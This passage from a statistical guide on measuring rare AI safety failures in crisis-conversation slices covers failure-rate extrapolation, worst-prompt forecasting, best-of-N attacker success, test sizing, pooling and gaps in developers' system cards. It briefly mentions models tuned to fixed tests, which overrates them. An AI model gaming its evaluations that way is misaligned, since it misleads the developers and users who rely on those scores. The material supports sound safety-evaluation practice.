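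blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × variant.

At α = 0 the replies come from the variant, and at α = 1 from the original model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below about 50%. The method has three steps:

1. Start near the original model and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, with 10 replies at each step, until at least half the replies are failures.
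2. Move back towards the original with up to 100 replies at each step, and stop when a step produces no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and read off its value at α = 1.

Suppose the failure rate is 40% at α = 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.6. The rate falls fourfold with each step of 0.1, so four steps later, at α = 1, it should be 2.5%/4⁴, or about one in 10,000. The evaluator gets this forecast from a few hundred replies, none of them from the original model.

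But the forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the measured points. If the rate fell eightfold per step after α = 0.6, the true figure would be about one in 160,000, and if it only halved, one in 640. Chance can also skew the forecast: with 100 replies at α = 0.6, the evaluator would see exactly one failure about 20% of the time, and the fitted line would then give about one in 140,000. The real method uses smaller steps, which provide more points and make the forecast less sensitive to any one of them. Stopping at the first point without a failure probably also raises the forecast failure rate slightly, since a point with unusually few failures is more likely to be left out of the fit.

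Pernice and Aranguri tested logit path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They took the requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They checked how well estimates from logit path extrapolation and from plain sampling separated the two groups. Logit path extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

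The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting requests, not to estimating their rates. Separating the two groups depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would separate them equally well. Pernice and Aranguri plot forecasts against measured rates for individual requests but report no average error. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they drew those samples directly from the variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had first looked for a better setting.

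The method needs the logits of both models at every token, so in practice only developers and people who study open models can use it. It tolerates an imperfect grader better than importance sampling does. At points where the model fails 2% or 10% of the time, a false-flag rate of one in 10,000 hardly matters, so little of that error reaches the estimate at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. The evidence comes from one small model and one type of failure, which is weak support for relying on the line in a crisis slice.

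### Extreme-value forecasting

Even a perfect estimate of a model's failure rate on one prompt is a poor guide to its rate when the same question is reworded. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite. Fresh samples for 100 of the requests confirmed that wording matters. With 100 attempts per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites.

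A developer therefore also needs to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller test. They estimate the failure probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities. They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, they note the share *S* of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit the line

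log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for the upper tail of many common distributions. Setting *S* to 1/*n*, solving for ψ and converting it back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

The line means that −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. It should be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts, a failure probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for 100,000 prompts, or 1.7%. Evaluators can thus forecast a prompt that fails once in 60 attempts from a test in which no prompt fails more than once in 10,000.

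Jones and colleagues also use the individual probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure when a model answers *n* different prompts once each. Any-failure-in-*K* is the corresponding measure for *K* answers to the same prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and they occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the prompts.

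Some forecasts were far off, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model writes one fixed sentence, because it takes only a single pass through the model to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 real replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether its failure probability would exceed 50%. They chose substances for which no prompt in the first 100 had reached 50%, but these failures were still far more common than one in a million.

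Unlike the methods that need a variant, extreme-value forecasting can work from replies alone, so outside evaluators can use it on closed models. However, even a million replies, 100 to each of 10,000 prompts, are too few to distinguish a prompt's failure probability of one in 10,000 from zero. Importance sampling could estimate such small probabilities with less computation when the model's weights are available.

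The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A test set of hard prompts therefore can't be used to forecast failures in ordinary traffic, and attackers who adapt to the model can make any forecast too low. Even when the assumption holds, the fit can fail because it uses only ten prompts. If those prompts are paraphrases of one or two crisis scenarios, they contain little information about the worst scenario missing from the test set.

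Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts in a way that avoids that difficulty. They divided 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% to predict the worst failure probability among the rest, and found good agreement. With 25 rewrites per request, nearly every request had versions in both parts. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but not for new requests.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which an attacker would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a calculation that treated the observed success rates as the true ones. Their method needs only the graded replies, but it assumes that attempts are independent and that success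 probabilities follow a Beta distribution. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt produces no success in 100 attempts 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as a request that never succeeds. Yet it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and only the assumed distribution determines how many requests of each kind the forecast includes.

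## Planning and reporting a slice evaluation

Suppose a company's chatbot mishandles about 4% of crisis messages, and the company will switch to a new model only if it mishandles fewer than 1% of them. Before seeing any replies, the evaluator has to decide how many prompts to use and how many failures would block the release.

### How many prompts an acceptance test needs

In an acceptance test, the new model passes if it fails no more than *c* of *n* independent prompts. The evaluator picks *n* so that a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

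Σ (from *k* = 0 to *c*) C(*n*, *k*) 0.01ᵏ 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05.

If no failures are allowed, this reduces to 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 299, in line with the rule of three. But a test this small rejects most good models. One that fails only 0.5% of the time would pass 22% of the time. Allowing some failures takes more prompts and gives good models a better chance:

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if it is 0.2% |
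|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

The evaluator has to choose a row of the table before testing, because moving down the table after a failure raises the chance of approving a model that fails too often. An evaluator who runs 299 prompts, extends the test to 473 after a failure (the size that allows one failure), and then to 628 if necessary would approve a model with a 1% failure rate about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

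If the company hopes for a failure rate of about 0.5%, 2,000 prompts is a reasonable size. The model can then have at most 12 failures and still pass, provided that people have confirmed every flagged reply and the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the confirmed failure rate has to be below 0.9%, and the maximum drops to 10 confirmed failures. A new model with exactly 10 would pass, with a one-sided upper limit of 0.85% on the confirmed rate, or 0.94% after allowing for the missed failures.

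### How many prompts a comparison needs

For two models with failure rates *a* and *b*, tested on separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) ] / (*a* − *b*)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Distinguishing 2% from 4% takes

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 prompts per model.

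If the new model's true failure rate is 0.5%, about 280 prompts are enough to show that it fails less often than an old model with a 4% failure rate. Testing against the 1% limit takes more prompts, so that limit determines the size of the test in this example.

Giving both models the same prompts, and asking for several answers to each, reduces the number further. Miller derives a version of the formula that covers both:

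*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K* ) / (*a* − *b*)².

Here ω² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the difference between the two models' failure probabilities. The σ² terms are the average variances of single answers to a fixed prompt, and *K* is the number of answers each model gives per prompt. Suppose that half of each model's single-answer variance comes from random answers, and that the two models' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Then distinguishing 2% from 4% takes:

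| Design | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts, one answer each | 1,140 |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 870 |
| Same prompts, five answers each | 415 |
| Same prompts, unlimited answers | 300 |

The evaluator has to estimate these variances from a pilot or from earlier models.

When the number of prompts is fixed, the same reasoning gives the smallest difference that the test can detect. If an old model has a 4% failure rate on the 139 emergencies in HealthBench, a new model's rate would have to be about 13% for an unpaired test to have an 80% chance of detecting the deterioration. Improvement is even harder to show. Even if the new model never failed, an exact paired test would detect the improvement only if the old model failed at least six prompts, which happens only 48% of the time.

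Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a study that finds no change should state how large a change it could have missed. He also recommends a null test, in which the evaluator compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. If the difference isn't close to zero, something in the test setup is producing differences that the evaluator would otherwise attribute to a new model. Kaplan's tests of self-interest and of acceptance of human oversight have 180 prompts each, but he counts each test as 30 independent questions because the prompts come in groups of six paraphrases.

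One of Kaplan's experiments shows why an evaluation plan should specify the model's settings. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until that share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share grew. Kaplan tested only one model here and damaged it on purpose, but an evaluator whose company sometimes shortens or disables reasoning to save money should test with reasoning on and off.

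### Sampling a rare slice from real traffic

The company also wants to know how many bad replies its users will get, so the evaluator replays past conversations with the new model. If crisis conversations make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 4,000 contains about four of them, which is too few to estimate how often the model fails in the slice. Stratified sampling avoids this problem by drawing separately from each part of the traffic, here 2,000 conversations from the slice and 2,000 from the rest.

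Suppose the new model fails 10 of the 2,000 crisis conversations (0.5%) and 4 of the 2,000 others (0.2%). Adding these up gives 14 failures in 4,000, or 0.35%, but this is not the failure rate in real traffic because the sample contains 500 times too many crises. The evaluator has to weight each part by its real share. With *q* for the prevalence of the slice, *f* for its failure rate and *g* for the failure rate elsewhere,

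overall rate = *qf* + (1 − *q*)*g* = 0.001 × 0.5% + 0.999 × 0.2% = 0.2%.

If *q* comes from a separate sample, the variance of this estimate is approximately

*q*² Var(*f*) + (1 − *q*)² Var(*g*) + (*f* − *g*)² Var(*q*).

Nearly all of it comes from the middle term. The standard error is 0.10 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.07 points that 4,000 random conversations would give. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the evaluator would take only about six of the 4,000 conversations from the slice. Drawing half from the slice makes sense because the company cares about the crisis failures themselves.

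Those failures occur in *qf* of all conversations, or 5 per million. The relative errors of *q* and *f* combine like the sides of a right triangle:

relative SE of *qf* ≈ √( (relative SE of *q*)² + (relative SE of *f*)² ).

With 10 failures, the relative standard error of the failure rate *f* is 32%. If the evaluator found 100 crises in 100,000 random conversations, the relative standard error of the prevalence *q* is 10%, and that of their product is 33%. An approximate 95% interval for the product runs from 2.6 to 9.6 failures per million conversations. If the prevalence estimate came from four crises in 4,000 conversations, the combined relative standard error would be 59% and the interval would run from 1.6 to 16. Estimating prevalence from a larger sample therefore narrows the interval, and the evaluator can do this by labeling more conversations without generating new replies.

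Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty in *q*. As OpenAI warned about its own figures, small changes in how a company defines or detects a crisis can shift the prevalence considerably. The evaluator can show the effect on the result by repeating the calculation with half and twice the prevalence, which gives 2.5 and 10 failures per million.

A harder problem is that the conversations a classifier flags, from which the evaluator samples, don't exactly match the slice. Some crises remain among the unflagged conversations, where each of the 2,000 sampled conversations represents about 500 in every million. If one of them were a missed crisis with a bad reply, the estimate would rise from 5 per million to about 505. If none were, the evaluator would have learned little about missed crises. It helps to sample separately from a third group, the conversations the classifier is unsure about.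 If that group makes up 1% of traffic and the evaluator draws 1,000 conversations from it, each represents 10 per million, so a missed crisis with a bad reply there adds 10 to the estimate instead of 500.

### Borrowing information from related slices

The 2,000 crisis conversations contain smaller slices that may matter on their own. Suppose 40 of the conversations come from new mothers, and the new model fails on two of those (5%). Based on these 40 alone, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.6% to 17%, which is too wide to be much use.

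A hierarchical model narrows this by assuming that related slices have similar failure rates. It estimates the average rate and how much slices differ, then pulls each slice's estimate towards the average. Small slices move a lot and large ones hardly at all. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the movement towards the average shrinkage. In a simple version, the other slices count as *m* extra prompts with the average failure rate *g*:

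pooled estimate = (*x* + *mg*) / (*n* + *m*),

where *x* is the number of failures among the slice's own *n* prompts. Suppose the average is 0.5% and the slices are similar enough that *m* is 200:

| Slice | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 40 | 0% | 3 in 720, or 0.4% |
| 2 failures in 40 | 5% | 3 in 240, or 1.25% |
| 50 failures in 1,000 | 5% | 51 in 1,200, or 4.25% |

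If the slices are that similar, pooled estimates are closer to the true failure rates on average than separate ones. Two failures in 40 can easily be bad luck. At a true rate of 0.5%, a slice of 40 has a 1.7% chance of two or more failures, but there is a 29% chance that at least one of 20 such slices will have that many.

But suppose the model fails 5% of new mothers. The pooled estimate would then average 1.25%, a quarter of the true rate. After two failures, its 95% interval would run from 0.3% to 3.0%, which excludes the true rate. The pooling assumption implies that only about one slice in 27,000 has a failure rate of 5% or more, but a slice can be an exception for reasons that don't show up in the other slices, such as symptoms the model mistakes for ordinary tiredness. This is a serious weakness of pooling for safety decisions, because evaluators often look at slices to find such exceptions.

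The UK AI Security Institute has released software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suited to evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. The models treat each slice's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as drawn from a bell curve around a shared average. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average over all the questions is about 78% because most of them test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains.

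The starting assumptions in that example would be a poor choice for rare failures. Luettgau and colleagues give the average log-odds a prior centred on 0 (a rate of 50%) with a standard deviation of 1, so a rate of 0.5% is more than five standard deviations away. With this prior applied directly to a slice with 10 failures in 2,000 prompts, the most likely rate would move from 0.5% to about 0.75%. Their prior for the spread between domains is also narrow. It implies an expected standard deviation of at most about 0.2, but on the log-odds scale a slice that fails 5% of the time is 2.3 above an average of 0.5%. The thousands of answers in their example outweighed these priors, but 40 prompts would not. They do recommend first simulating data from the priors to see whether the results are plausible, which would reveal both problems.

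Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small slices. If the old model fails 10 of 2,000 prompts and the new one fails none of 40, the exact intervals for their failure rates are 0.2% to 0.9% and 0% to 8.8%. The first interval lies inside the second only because 40 prompts are too few to estimate the new model's failure rate precisely.

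The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes an approach similar to that of Luettgau and colleagues. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Release decisions should use accuracy on the wider population, because future users will send new messages. On data from 22 AI models, hierarchical statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the gain in precision may not carry over to slices with very few failures.

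Partial pooling is best used to decide which slices to examine next. The evaluator should print the raw counts beside every pooled estimate and never judge a slice safe on the pooled estimate alone. For the new mothers, 300 more prompts would resolve most of the uncertainty, since the model would fail about 15 of them if its true failure rate were 5% and one or two if it were 0.5%.

### What developers report

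To check a slice score, a reader needs the number of prompts, how the evaluator chose them, the number of answers per prompt, the grader's accuracy and a labelled interval. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from September 2026, give only part of this information for their simulated conversations about mental health.

| | Anthropic, suicide and self-harm | OpenAI, mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
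|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | Not given with the scores | Not given in the description |
| Selection | Policy experts write each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics | Cases that existing models handled badly, with adversarial simulated users |
| Repeats | Not given for this slice (ten per scenario in a new test of influence operations) | Not given in the description |
| Grader accuracy | Not given with the scores | Not given in the description |
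| Intervals | A ± figure without a confidence level | Not mentioned here (95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts) |
| Warnings | Scores are not comparable between risk areas | Error rates do not represent average traffic |

OpenAI is clearer about selection, and its warning prevents the most likely misreading. Anthropic's error margins are more useful for judging whether a difference is real, but the reader has to guess whether they are 95% intervals or standard errors. Without the app's standing instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (±14%) of the conversations and an earlier model, Mythos 5, in 54% (±14%). A margin of ±14% fits about 50 independent conversations if it is a 95% interval, or about 12 if it is one standard error. The 95% interval is more likely, because the models that Anthropic ran in only one reasoning setting all have scores that are multiples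 of 2%, as they would with 50 conversations.

Even then, the margin may be too narrow. If the 50 conversations were ten runs of each of five scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 within a scenario, they would give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the margin would be about ±33%. Anthropic calls the two models comparable, which is fair with either margin. In the app, Fable 5 scored 100%, and the card gives no margin for that score. By the rule of three, 50 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

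The DistressBench researchers showed that better reporting is possible by publishing the number of conversations, the three answers to each and 95% intervals, and by checking their graders against clinicians on a small sample. But an interval based only on the number of prompts doesn't account for the choice of grader, which Messing found to be the largest source of variance in scores on AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons.

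The problem extends well beyond system cards. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty and running statistics directly on a grader's raw scores as the status quo. Lack of software is now a weak excuse, because a free library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* calculates sample sizes, runs paired tests and corrects for multiple comparisons. He used it on nine models' published scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. He had only the overall scores, and a paired test on the individual answers might have found more of the gaps significant.

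Official guidance on slice evaluation is still incomplete. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends power analysis and checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Both recommendations apply directly to crisis slices, but the document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out refusal tests, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

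One short paragraph would be enough to report the results for the company's new model. It would say that the model failed 10 of 2,000 crisis conversations, answering each once at the app's settings. The conversations were drawn at random from those that a classifier had flagged and reviewers had confirmed. People checked every reply the grader flagged, and the grader caught an estimated 90% of failures. If that estimate is right, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.94%, below the 1% maximum set in advance. The old model failed 80 of the same conversations.

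### Fixed or refreshed tests

When evaluators test the next version of the model, they will have to decide whether to reuse the same 2,000 conversations. Reusing them keeps scores comparable over time, but refreshing the set lets it cover new risks and makes it harder to train on.

OpenAI now warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In October 2025, it reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of safe replies to messages with self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933, which nearly halved the failure rate. A month later, the GPT-5.1 card showed no improvement, with model versions of the same dates scoring 0.893 each. On emotional reliance, the score of the earlier, August version rose from 0.507 to 0.688 between the two reports, although the model was supposedly the same. The tables don't give uncertainty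 intervals or the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell whether chance or a change to the test caused these differences.

Still, a test that never changes stops being useful once models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. OpenAI has dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models saturated them in this way. It also considers HealthBench close to the point where noise hides further progress. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by only 1.3 points on HealthBench, but by 4.2 points on a newer version for clinicians.

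Risks also change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations with 16 new scenarios that include less obvious manipulation, and began counting partial help as a failure. A drop in the score could therefore come from the harder scenarios, the stricter grading or the model.

Prompts from public tests can also end up in training data. The usual defence is to keep the prompts private. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute datasets and get comparative results for leading models. A group of clinicians could in principle submit crisis conversations this way without publishing them. A developer can still tune a model to its own private test, though. A company that uses the same 2,000 conversations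 to pick the best of ten candidate models will overrate the winner, even if none of the candidates trained on those conversations.

Whenever the test changes, the evaluator should run the old model on the new version. Suppose the old model failed 4% of last year's prompts and fails 8% of this year's harder ones, while the new model fails 4% of this year's. The new model has halved the failure rate on the same prompts, but comparing its score with the old model's score from last year would show no progress. Both companies print scores for earlier models beside those for the new one, which is the right comparison to read. The evaluator should run the old model before the company retires it, while it is still available.

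The best crisis slice probably combines 1,000 private conversations that stay the same with 1,000 new ones for each release, drawn from recent traffic by the same rules. The fixed half shows change over time, and the new half shows whether the fixed half still represents what users write. If the old model does equally well on both halves but the new model does much better on the fixed half than on the new half, the new model has probably been tuned to the fixed half. With halves of this size, the evaluator can reliably detect that gap only if it is at least about as large as 2% versus 4%.
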